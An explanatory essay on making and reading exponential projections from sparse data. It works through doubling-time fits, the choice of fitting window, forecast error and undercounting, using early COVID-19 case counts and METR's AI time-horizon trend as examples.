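# Communicating and acting on exponential projections from sparse early data

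## Exponential growth, and the difference between a projection and a prediction

An exponential projection takes a quantity that multiplies by the same factor in each equal span of time and calculates how large it will become if that continues. People make such projections of epidemics, populations and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems, often from only a handful of measurements. The method needs so little data that anyone can use it early, but it also magnifies every error in that data, so few people fully trust the result, even among those who calculate it. *Rationalist prepper thread*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong in late January 2020, shows most of the difficulties.

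The thread was about the new coronavirus in Wuhan. Its author wrote that the number of infected people was doubling every two days, and that a straight extrapolation implied that "the whole population of Earth will be ill in March". The author also gave a second view, that the statistics missed many mild cases, so the disease was less deadly than it looked and probably not everybody would catch it. The author added, "We just don't know yet", and advised readers to stay at home, see fewer people, wear masks and gloves, and collect a month's supply of food, water and other essentials, because a pandemic might disrupt food production.

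When a commenter asked where the two-day figure came from, the author cited five counts from Wikipedia: 830 cases on 23 January, 1,287 on the 24th, 1,975 on the 25th, 2,744 on the 26th and 4,515 on the 27th. Doubling every two days would have multiplied the first count by 4 over those four days. It actually grew by a factor of 5.4, so the claim, if anything, slightly understated the growth. The arithmetic about March is also correct. Getting from 4,515 cases to roughly 8 billion people takes about 21 doublings, which at two days each is six weeks and ends in the second week of March.

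Few of the replies accepted the conclusion. One commenter asked why anybody would expect exponential growth to continue when almost all other epidemics had made only a few people ill, and told readers outside China with no plans to travel there to do nothing. Another suspected that some of the apparent growth was old cases coming to light, because the five days were exactly those of international attention, which would have raised the discovery rate. The author replied that the doubling went back to 16 January, with a roughly hundredfold rise in 12 days. Another objection was that many illnesses rise like this when they first appear, then peak and decline.

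One reader estimated their own risk of dying. They started with the median forecast of 311,000 infections from the forecasting site Metaculus and multiplied it by ten to allow for a much larger outbreak. They then assumed that one infected person in a hundred would die, and adjusted for age, city life and frequent colds. The result was about six in a million, which seemed too low to worry about. Someone objected that a median is the wrong starting point when the danger lies in rare but enormous outbreaks.

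These people were partly responding to different claims. The author had said what a trend implied, but the commenter who recommended doing nothing answered as though the author had said what would happen. The suspicion about discovery rates was about whether the measured rate was real, and the advice to buy food didn't depend on believing the sentence about March. That March the world was in a pandemic, but the whole world was not ill, so it matters a good deal which of these claims one takes the thread to have made.

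### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its present size. In symbols,

N(t) = N(0)·e^(rt),

where N(0) is the starting value, t is time and r is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. The doubling time D is the time after which e^(rD) equals 2. Taking logarithms gives D = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 divided by r.

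Suppose a town has 100 cases and an estimated growth rate of 0.1 per day. Cases would double every 6.9 days, reaching about 200 after one week, 1,640 after four weeks, and 110,000 after ten weeks. If the true rate is 0.07 per day, the doubling time is 9.9 days, only three days longer, but the ten-week figure drops to about 13,400. A growth rate 30% lower makes the result about eight times smaller, and this factor grows the further ahead one projects.

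On an ordinary chart, exponential growth is a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply, and it is hard to tell by eye from other curves with that shape. On a logarithmic chart, it is a straight line. Equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, so it climbs the same height in each equal span of time. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation also gives a straight line, ln N(t) = ln N(0) + rt, whose slope is the growth rate r. If growth slows, the line bends towards the horizontal, and if the doubling time shrinks, it bends upwards.

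Growth usually slows because something it depends on runs out. An epidemic, for example, runs out of people who can still catch the disease. The result is an S-curve, which starts almost exponentially, steepens, and then levels off towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up, and the quantity adds the most per day when it is halfway there. With only five early data points, the bottom of an S-curve looks the same as a true exponential, so the commenter who expected the illness to peak and the author who extended the line could both cite the same data.

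### Projection, prediction and scenario

Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions because the temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people choose to emit, which a climate model can't determine. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines the terms in its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021). A projection is a possible future course of some quantity, often computed with a model, and is conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. A prediction, or forecast, is an attempt to estimate what will actually happen, starting from the present state of the system, and it usually comes with probabilities. A scenario is a plausible and internally consistent account of how the driving forces may develop. A climate projection therefore describes what would follow under a particular scenario, such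 as one in which emissions halve by some date.

Epidemic modellers make nearly the same distinction. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones. It acknowledges that every forecaster also makes assumptions, for instance about how people will behave. But forecasters have to include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the final probabilities, while modellers who make scenario projections fix a few chosen assumptions and usually don't assign them probabilities.

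The missing probabilities are also what would turn one into the other. If scenarios A and B exclude each other and cover everything that might happen, then

P(outcome) = P(outcome | A)·P(A) + P(outcome | B)·P(B).

Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of being full if growth continues and a 5% chance if it slows, and the modeller thinks there is a 25% chance that growth will continue. The overall chance that hospitals will be full is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or about 24%. The 80% is a projection that assumes continued growth. A forecast like the 24% also requires a probability that growth will continue, which the LessWrong author declined to give, writing "We just don't know yet".

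Usage varies somewhat. In *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, a study of chickenpox in Nanjing, "projection" means only the case where past dynamics continue, and "scenario" means a projection under a deliberately assumed change, such as a different vaccination rate. Sometimes the scenarios differ only in the shape of the curve. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* covers the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It starts from 2,073 cases in July 2026 and, for mid-January 2027, projects about 2,435 cases on a logistic curve, 3,508 on an S-curve that levels off more gradually, and 10,839 if the recent increase stays constant. The paper presents all three as conditional planning scenarios, not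 calibrated predictions.

A projection's condition may even have failed before anyone reads it. SPI-M-O, a group of modellers who advised the British government during the pandemic, regularly extended the current trend a few weeks ahead. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021), dated 26 May, used data up to 24 May. England had relaxed its restrictions on 17 May, but infections take weeks to lead to hospital admissions and deaths, so the data could not fully reflect changes from the previous two or three weeks. The group therefore told readers to treat the figures as counterfactuals, meaning what might have happened without the relaxation. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 8 December 2021* (2021) included a warning that the figures could not yet reflect the rapid rise of the Omicron variant. Such figures make poor predictions, but they can still serve as a baseline for judging how far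 a change has shifted the old trend.

### A correct projection of something that never happened

Vallance and Whitty (2020) gave an unusually clear example in *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)*. On 21 September 2020, they told the British public that the epidemic was doubling roughly every seven days. Patrick Vallance, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, explained that if the doubling continued, 5,000 cases a day would become 10,000 after one week, 20,000 after two and 40,000 after three. That would mean about 50,000 cases a day by mid-October and, a month later, more than 200 deaths a day. He called continued doubling "quite a big if", said twice that the graph was not a prediction, and added that measures already in place should slow the growth.

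The curve on the slide reached 49,000 cases on 13 October. *Tracking UK Covid-19 cases* (Oke, Howdon and Heneghan, 2020) plotted the daily counts against it and found that by that date the two had diverged significantly and the projection had not come true. This doesn't show that Vallance was wrong, because his projection was conditional on cases continuing to double every week. It would have been false if cases had kept doubling and still not reached 49,000. Cases did not keep doubling every week, and the purpose of the briefing was to stop them from doing so.

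But the defence doesn't cover the remark that the epidemic was doubling every seven days "at the moment", which was an unconditional claim about September. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that this rate came from the faster end of the available estimates. The latest update from SAGE, the government's own advisory group, had put growth at 2–7% a day, which means doubling every 10 to 35 days. At 7% a day, the same calculation gives about 21,600 cases on 13 October and doesn't reach 49,000 until 25 October. Full Fact also pointed out that the country would probably not have reported 49,000 cases even if the outbreak had grown as fast as the slide assumed, because confirming that many would have taken more tests than it was likely to have. The slide plotted reported cases, so its projection also needed a condition about testing.

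A more general worry is that a conditional statement lets its author avoid too much responsibility. Writing about official population figures, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz argued in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984) that even a doubling time given alone is an implicit projection, because it invites readers to suppose that the rate will last, and the author can later deny having suggested it. He described a division of responsibility in which the statistical office answers only for working out what its assumptions imply, and the user answers for treating the result as a forecast. That seems fair when the office shows several sets of assumptions and the user can weigh them. It is harder to accept when a speaker shows the public a single curve to urge action. Because the speaker chose that curve's assumptions over all the others available, listeners will reasonably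 infer that they deserve to be taken seriously.

A projection can be tested even though it is conditional. In early 2021, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined the work of several modelling teams, began publishing projections six months ahead. According to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of that work, performance varied both with whether the scenario's assumptions held and with how well the teams had calibrated their models. The assumptions held for 22 weeks on average before something, often a new variant, invalidated them. During those weeks, one could check whether the projected outcomes followed from the assumptions.

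### The time horizon of AI systems

AI research has a growth curve of the same kind. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a system's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system can work unattended; AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine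 learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are for skilled people new to the project.

The trend comes from two fits, one on top of the other. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks ranging from a second to 30 hours of human work, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran AI models released between 2019 and 2025 about eight times on each. For each model they fitted

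p = σ(β·(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic curve again, used this time to keep p between 0 and 1. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. They then plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

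Kwa and colleagues also extended the trend, using what they called naive extrapolation, and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Their abstract uses the word "predicts", but the claim is conditional on the results carrying over to real software work, so by the IPCC's definitions it is a projection. Measured horizons have now reached the limits of the test. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

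The steps for making an exponential projection usable are much the same whether the data describe infections or AI models. Forecasters have to estimate the doubling time from a few data points, correct it for what the early data miss, judge how long the growth can last, and express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities or scenarios that readers will understand. People then have to decide which precautions to take before that uncertainty is resolved, and later score the projection against what happened.

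## Estimating the doubling time from a few points

The five case counts that the LessWrong author cited are enough to estimate a doubling time with a pocket calculator. One fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts and converts its slope into a doubling time. This calculation is easier than judging how far to trust the result.

### Fitting a line to five counts

Number the days from 23 January 2020 as 0 to 4.

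| Day (t) | Total cases | Natural logarithm (y) | New cases that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 6.721 | |
| 1 | 1,287 | 7.160 | 457 |
| 2 | 1,975 | 7.588 | 688 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 7.917 | 769 |
| 4 | 4,515 | 8.415 | 1,771 |

The standard method, least squares, picks the line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. Its slope is

r = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

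where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. The average day is 2, so the five values of t − t̄ are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. The average of y cancels out, which leaves

r = (−2 × 6.721 − 7.160 + 7.917 + 2 × 8.415) / 10 = 0.414 per day.

The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.414, or about 1.7 days.

The points typically lie within about 0.041 of the line on the logarithmic scale, or about 4% of the count. Dividing 0.041 by √10 gives the standard error of the slope, 0.013. With only five points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, compared with about two when data are plentiful. The interval for the growth rate is therefore 0.373 to 0.456 per day, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.5 to 1.9 days.

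### Why the interval is too narrow

Most of the apparent precision of this five-point estimate is false, because the standard error formula assumes that each point misses the line independently of the others. The points are running totals, so each one includes the one before. Of the 4,515 cases on 27 January, 2,744 were already in the previous day's figure. Adding up counts smooths out their fluctuations, so the points stay close to the line even when the daily numbers are erratic.

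Fitting the daily new cases instead gives almost the same slope, 0.418 per day, because in exponential growth new cases rise at the same rate as the total. But the standard error is 0.099, more than seven times larger, and the 95% interval for the growth rate runs from −0.01 to 0.84. That range includes both doubling every 20 hours and no growth at all. The outbreak was clearly growing, since daily cases had nearly quadrupled, but four noisy counts are too few to estimate the rate with much precision.

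King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the same problem using simulated epidemics with known parameters. They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted a standard epidemic model to both the raw and the cumulative counts to estimate the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Both kinds of data gave roughly correct estimates on average, but with cumulative counts, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues recommend never fitting models to cumulative data.

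Published work on the West African Ebola epidemic fits this pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 modelling papers. Among models that reported a 95% interval for the reproduction number, the median interval was about 85% narrower for the 11 that used cumulative counts than for the 5 that used separate, mostly weekly, counts. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the simulation, but it suggests that modellers were making this mistake during a real emergency.

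Switching to daily counts fixes only part of the problem, because any interval of this kind measures how far the points fall from the line. If health workers find a larger share of cases each day, the points can lie perfectly on a line that is too steep, and the interval will be narrow around the wrong value.

### How the error grows with distance

If the true growth rate differs from the estimate by δ per day, the projection after τ days is wrong by a factor of e^(δτ). For the line through the five totals, the variance of the error in the projected logarithm is

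s²·(1 + 1/n + d²/Σ(t − t̄)²),

where s is the scatter of 0.041, n is the number of points and d is the distance from the middle of the data to the date in question. Thirty days after the last count, d is 32, and the standard error comes to 0.42. Two standard errors are then 0.84, and e^0.84 is 2.3, so the projection would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction.

This calculation assumes that the data always return to a fixed trend line, so a jump in cases above the line on Tuesday does not change the number expected on Wednesday. That is reasonable if the jump comes from a laboratory clearing a day's backlog, but less so if more people really became infected, because they will infect others and raise the whole later course of the epidemic.

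The alternative is a random walk with drift. Each day the logarithm rises by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next day starts from wherever that left it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this model for the falling costs of technologies, and their derivation of its forecast error works for any series of this kind. After τ more steps,

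y(t + τ) = y(t) + μτ + (the sum of τ future shocks).

The forecaster doesn't know μ and uses the average of the last m steps, μ̂, in its place. The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ, and the error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ future shocks).

If the shocks are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of τ of them has variance σ²τ. The average of m steps has variance σ²/m, and multiplying by τ turns this into σ²τ²/m. Adding the two parts gives the variance of the whole error,

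σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The term τ comes from unforeseeable shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from only m steps. The two are equal when τ = m, where the forecast horizon is as long as the period of past data. At longer horizons, the estimated drift is the larger source of error.

The five totals give four daily steps of 0.439, 0.428, 0.329 and 0.498. Their average is 0.423, close to the slope of the fitted line, and σ is 0.070. For a projection thirty days ahead, τ + τ²/m = 30 + 225 = 255, so the standard error is 1.12, and two standard errors correspond to a factor of about 9. The table also compares the two methods for shorter projections.

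| Days ahead | Two standard errors, fixed line | Two standard errors, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Both curves fit the same data well, and the choice between them hardly affects the projection for tomorrow's count. For a projection a month out, the choice determines whether the result is rough or nearly useless.

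Even these factors are too small, because four steps give a poor estimate of σ. Farmer and Lafond show that the error then follows Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. The average squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 3 when m is 4. The corrected 95% interval at 30 days is a factor of 3.8 for the fixed line and 35 for the random walk. The formula also assumes independent shocks, and errors are larger still if days of fast growth tend to follow one another.

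Forecasts of the Ebola epidemic also became less accurate further into the future. Chretien and colleagues compared published forecasts with the case numbers the World Health Organization later reported, and found that the average percentage error rose by 29% with each additional week ahead. They judged that forecasts made early in the epidemic were reasonable for several weeks ahead but increasingly inaccurate beyond that.

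Both formulas allow for a poor estimate of the growth rate, but they assume that the underlying rate is constant. When growth slows, the actual count can fall far outside either interval. Projecting the January counts 30 days ahead, to 26 February 2020, gives 1.1 billion cases with the fixed line and 1.5 billion with the random walk. Even with the factor of 35, the lower end for the random walk is about 42 million. On 29 March, a month after the projected date, the worldwide total was 657,140 confirmed cases.

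### Early estimates for Wuhan

Epidemiologists with better data than five totals from Wikipedia also disagreed by much more than their intervals suggested. Park, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence*, searched for research that had appeared by 21 February 2020. Three published studies estimated the doubling time in Wuhan at between 6.4 and 7.4 days. Two preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, estimated it at 4.6 days (interval 4.2 to 5.1) and 2.9 days (interval 2.0 to 4.1), and their intervals don't overlap.

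Over 30 days, a doubling time of 7.4 days multiplies cases by 17, and one of 2.9 days multiplies them by about 1,300. A planner who relied on a single paper and its interval would not have seen how much the estimates varied. The 1.7 days from the five totals is shorter than all of these estimates, which gives some support to the commenter who suspected that old cases were only now being found.

The shorter estimates were closer to what happened in Europe. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) fitted daily confirmed cases from many European countries before strong restrictions took effect, and found an average doubling time of just under 3 days, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. Hospital and intensive care admissions in Italy, which depend less on how many people get tested, doubled every 2 to 3 days. SAGE had been working with a doubling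 time of 5 to 6 days. At that rate, cases grow five- to sevenfold in two weeks, compared with 25-fold if they double every 3 days. SAGE quickly revised its figure after 20 March, when Pellis and colleagues and a team at Public Health England independently presented estimates of 3 days to its modelling group.

Pellis and colleagues first give statistical reasons why the longer doubling-time estimates lasted so long. The early studies had few cases, uncertain or biased reporting, and only a short period of unrestrained growth to measure. Epidemics may also grow at different speeds in different places, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one team had already obtained a short doubling time from Chinese data in January 2020, and later reanalyses of early Chinese data did too.

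Pellis and colleagues also blame the way science rewards people for publishing first. The longer estimates came from the best-known modelling groups and appeared in the most prestigious journals, and later studies of severity and control measures built on them. In spring 2021, papers giving 5 to 7 days still dominated the citations. Pellis and colleagues are not neutral about this, since a high-impact journal had rejected their own paper twice, but their citation counts show which estimates received the attention. Whether or not they are right about the cause, several papers that repeat the same early figure do not independently confirm it.

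### How the fitting window changes the answer

Another reason for disagreement is the fitting window, the stretch of data used to fit the line. Pellis and colleagues warn that estimates are "highly sensitive" to this choice, particularly when numbers are small and noisy, growth is fast, and governments intervene quickly.

In *Pros and cons of estimating the reproduction number*, Nishiura, Chowell and colleagues (2010) fitted exponential curves to two periods of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan. From 5 to 17 May, the growth rate was 0.37 per day, a doubling time of 1.9 days. From 29 May to 14 July, it was 0.08 per day, a doubling time of 8.7 days. The early cases came largely from clusters in a few high schools, where students have many close contacts. The virus then spread into the wider population, and the share of cases among people under 20 fell from 83% to 67%. The early estimate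 described growth in those schools fairly well, but not in the country as a whole. An interval around the estimate would not have shown this, because the early data contained little information about how the virus would spread among adults.

METR's measurements of AI time horizons have the opposite pattern, with faster growth in more recent periods. The 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from models released since 2019. METR's January 2026 estimates, based on a larger set of tasks, were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new fit since 2019 still relies on the older measurements for models from before 2023.

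The table shows how much growth each doubling time implies over two years. The last column applies that growth to the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon in the January update, assuming that growth continues at the same rate.

| Fitting window | Doubling time | Growth in two years | 320 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (2025 paper) | 207 days | 12-fold | 61 hours |
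| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 300-fold | 1,600 hours |

Depending on the start date of the trend line, AI systems would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human either less than half a month or nearly ten months, at 167 working hours per month. The choice of tasks also matters, but less. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, which would mean 21-fold and 104-fold growth in two years.

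Doubling times of 131 and 89 days both fall below the 95% interval around the original 207 days, whose lower end was 166. They don't contradict that interval, because it covers only how much the slope might change with a different sample of tasks, assuming a single straight line since 2019. Kwa and colleagues computed it by bootstrapping. They resampled their families of tasks, the tasks within them and the individual runs 10,000 times, and refitted the line each time. They acknowledge that most of their uncertainty about the future comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether the results carry over to real work, and that real forecasts will have larger errors than their extrapolation.

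Fits to recent windows rest on few models. The 2025 paper reported low confidence in its 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. The January update covered 14 models, of which at most 12 could belong to the fit since 2024. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024, though it gave one of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023. Estimates from short windows also change as new points arrive. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days using models from 2024 alone, and by January 2026 the fit since 2024 had fallen to 109 days on the old tasks. Either real acceleration or a few unusually good models at the end of a short window would produce such a drop.

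### Choosing and disclosing a window

A longer window reduces random error. For a line through evenly spaced points, the standard error of the slope shrinks with the number of points to the power of 3/2, so halving the window nearly triples the error. In a random walk, halving the number of steps makes the standard error only about 1.4 times larger. But a long window may average over a real change and give a growth rate that no longer applies.

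Farmer and Lafond argue that one should use all the data if the process is stationary, meaning that its drift and variability stay the same. Otherwise, a shorter window or an average that gives older data less weight may do better. For technology costs, they found that errors fell as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. That is a good argument for starting with the long window, though costs that decline over decades are much steadier than an epidemic in its first month.

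The best reason to shorten a window is evidence other than the curve that something has changed. In Japan, the patients' ages showed that the epidemic had moved beyond the schools. A new case definition or a lockdown would also justify a shorter window. A line that merely looks steeper towards the end is a weaker reason, because noisy data often contain such stretches, and anyone who tries enough starting dates will find one that gives an impressive doubling time.

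If the forecaster has no such evidence, a mechanical rule for choosing the window at least keeps them from picking it by its result. For every European country with more than 1,000 cases by 27 March 2020, Pellis and colleagues used the nine days after the country's total reached 20 cases, and they reported adjusting this slightly for Denmark and Romania. They also identified the countries where the line fitted poorly and checked that leaving them out barely changed the average. They then tried a method that lets the growth rate vary over time and reached similar conclusions.

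Anyone publishing a doubling time should therefore report the first and last dates of the data, the reason for the start date, the number of points, whether the counts are daily or cumulative, and what the interval covers. They should also show results from at least one longer and one shorter window beside the main estimate, carried forward to the date that matters, because doubling times of 131 and 89 days look much more alike than the resulting projections of 255 and 1,600 hours. If the windows disagree and nothing outside the data favours one of them, the projection should be the whole range.

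Similar doubling times from different windows suggest that the choice of window matters little, but they don't rule out a bias that the windows share. The LessWrong author claimed a hundredfold rise in the 12 days from 16 January, which implies a doubling time of 1.8 days, very close to the 1.7 days from the last five counts. If doctors were finding a growing share of the cases throughout those 12 days, both figures are too short.

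## Correcting for what the early numbers miss

Ascertainment, the share of true cases that a count captures, connects the count to the epidemic. If N(t) is the true number of cases and a(t) is the ascertainment, the count is

C(t) = a(t)·N(t).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the slopes on a logarithmic chart add up:

observed growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of ascertainment.

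This identity holds for any epidemic and any way of counting. It shows a forecaster how much the counting would have had to improve for some other rate to be right, but not which rate is true.

### What the January counts would require

The five January counts grew at a fitted rate of 0.414 per day. If true cases were doubling every 6.4 days, the shortest of the three published estimates for Wuhan, they were growing at 0.108 per day. The remaining 0.306 per day would then have come from rising ascertainment, the share of cases that were counted. Over four days, that rate would multiply the share by e^(0.306 × 4), or about 3.4, so a count that captured 10% of cases on 23 January would have had to capture 34% by 27 January. Because the counts are running totals, these are shares of all cases to date, and the counted cases include older ones that doctors had missed and later found.

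The table repeats the calculation for the range of early Wuhan estimates, including the two preprints.

| If true cases doubled every | The share counted rose in four days by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 7.4 days | 3.6 |
| 6.4 days | 3.4 |
| 4.6 days | 2.9 |
| 2.9 days | 2.0 |

Ascertainment, the share of cases detected, can't exceed 100%, so better counting can imitate fast growth for a week or two but not for months. A 3.4-fold rise in ascertainment only requires a starting share below 29%, which is plausible for a new disease with few tests. But the LessWrong author claimed a hundredfold rise over 12 days. If the true doubling time was 6.4 days, ascertainment would have had to grow 27-fold in that time, from less than 4%. Thirty days at the same pace would require it to grow nearly 4,000-fold.

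China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The definition started out narrow and gradually took in milder cases and people with no known link to Wuhan or to another patient. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fitted exponential growth models to the daily reports to estimate how much each change affected them. According to HKU SPH's own summary of the study, *How would changes in case definitions affect inferences on the transmission dynamics*, China would have confirmed more than 230,000 cases if it had used the fifth version throughout and had enough tests. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University concluded from the study that the true epidemic may have been more than four times the size reported under the original definitions.

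So a 3.4-fold rise is conceivable, but these totals don't show that it happened between 23 and 27 January. Tsang and colleagues also assumed that each new definition would raise the share of cases detected, as the Johns Hopkins reviewers noted, so their model estimated the size of the increases without testing whether they happened. By contrast, *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, which used posts on the Chinese network Weibo to predict case counts, found an abrupt jump only when Hubei province, which includes Wuhan, began using the fifth version on 12 February, and judged the other changes relatively minor. The two studies can both be right, because a definition that hospitals adopt gradually could raise the share of cases detected without a visible jump.

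The 6.4-day doubling time still requires the share of infections counted to have more than tripled in four days, and neither study shows that. It seems more likely that true growth was faster than the published estimates and that counting also improved. *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*, which used 32,682 cases from the national surveillance system, put the median doubling time in the first phase of the epidemic at 3.6 days. With that figure, the share counted needs to have grown only 2.4-fold.

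A single change in case definition can badly distort a fit even if ascertainment is otherwise constant. The switch on 12 February added more than 15,000 cases in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. Even if the share of cases counted only doubles once, halfway through a 14-day window, the fitted slope rises by about 0.075 per day. That makes a true doubling time of 6.4 days look like 3.8. Fitting the two halves with a common slope and letting the line jump between them corrects for this. Tsang and colleagues conclude that estimates of growth rates and doubling times should account for such changes.

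### An undercount that stays the same

If the share of cases counted stays constant, the observed growth rate is the true one, but the count reaches any threshold later than the true number does. When one case in k is counted, the delay is log₂(k) doublings. A tenfold undercount therefore causes a delay of 3.3 doublings, which is less than six days if cases double every 1.7 days and three weeks if they double every 6.4 days. In 2014, American modellers multiplied Ebola case counts by 2.5 to correct for undercounting, which corresponds to a delay of 1.3 doublings.

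Undercounting of cases, a common objection to projections, doesn't affect the estimated growth rate unless the share of cases being reported changes. But if the real number of cases is far higher than the reported one, the epidemic is further along than it looks, and the disease kills a smaller fraction of the people who catch it than the reported numbers suggest, which was the LessWrong author's second view.

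k can't be estimated from the counts alone. In *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics*, Li, Dushoff and colleagues (2023) examined formulas meant to estimate it this way, which adapt a method for estimating population size from individuals who appear in more than one sample. The formulas treat yesterday's cases as if health workers had counted them twice, which they hadn't. During exponential growth, the simplest formula for the highest possible ascertainment reduces to 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the factor by which new cases grow per reporting period. For the January counts, λ is about 1.5, so the formula gives 40% regardless of the share of cases doctors were actually finding. Li and colleagues simulated epidemics with true shares between 5% and 60%, and the estimated bounds rarely contained the true share. They attribute the formulas' appeal to how plausible the answers look.

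An estimate of k therefore needs other information, such as a survey of a random sample or a count of deaths. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections*, work back from deaths. If a fraction p of infected people die, each exactly S days after infection, then d deaths imply d/p infections S days ago. With a doubling time of D days, the number of infections today is

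(d/p)·2^(S/D).

If 100 people have died, 1% of infections are fatal, and death comes 21 days after infection, then there were 10,000 infections three weeks ago. Today there are 97,000 if infections double every 6.4 days, 380,000 if they double every 4 days, and 1.28 million if they double every 3 days. The correction depends heavily on the doubling time, which is itself uncertain.

Assuming that every death comes exactly 21 days after infection, the average delay, also inflates the estimate. The delay varies, and in a growing epidemic most of the deaths so far come from recent infections that killed quickly. If the standard deviation is 8 days, the shortcut overestimates infections about twofold. Using a fuller method that allows for this variation, and assuming a 4-day doubling time and a fatality rate of 0.8% in every country, Brännström and colleagues estimated that on 25 March 2020 there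 were 11 times as many infections as reported cases in Germany and 123 times as many in Great Britain. Even if the exact factors are doubtful, differences between the raw case counts of two such countries mostly reflect differences in testing.

### Delays and unfinished cases

A constant delay between falling ill and entering the statistics has the same effect as reporting a constant fraction of cases. If the delay is w days and cases double every D days, today's count is the true count from w days ago. It is too low by a factor of 2^(w/D), but the growth rate is unaffected. In the first phase in Wuhan, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 20 days, according to the *Spatiotemporal analysis*. If cases double every 6.4 days, that delay alone leaves almost eight cases uncounted for each one reported.

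When the delay shrinks, the slope changes too. If w falls over time, health workers report the cases of several days at once, and

observed growth rate = true growth rate × (1 + days by which w falls per day).

A delay that shortens by half a day each day makes a true doubling time of 6.4 days look like 4.3 days. In Wuhan, the median delay fell from 20 days to 3 by the last phase of the epidemic, so this certainly happened to some extent. But for a true doubling time of 6.4 days to produce the January counts without any other improvement, the delay would have had to shrink by about 11 days over a four-day period, which is two-thirds of the entire fall.

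Sorting cases by the date of first symptoms removes this distortion but introduces the opposite one. Many people who fell ill this week have no diagnosis yet, so the latest counts are too low and the epidemic seems to be slowing. With a median delay of 20 days, each of the last 20 days is missing more than half of its eventual cases. A forecaster can leave these days out, or divide each day's count by the share of cases usually diagnosed in the time since that day.

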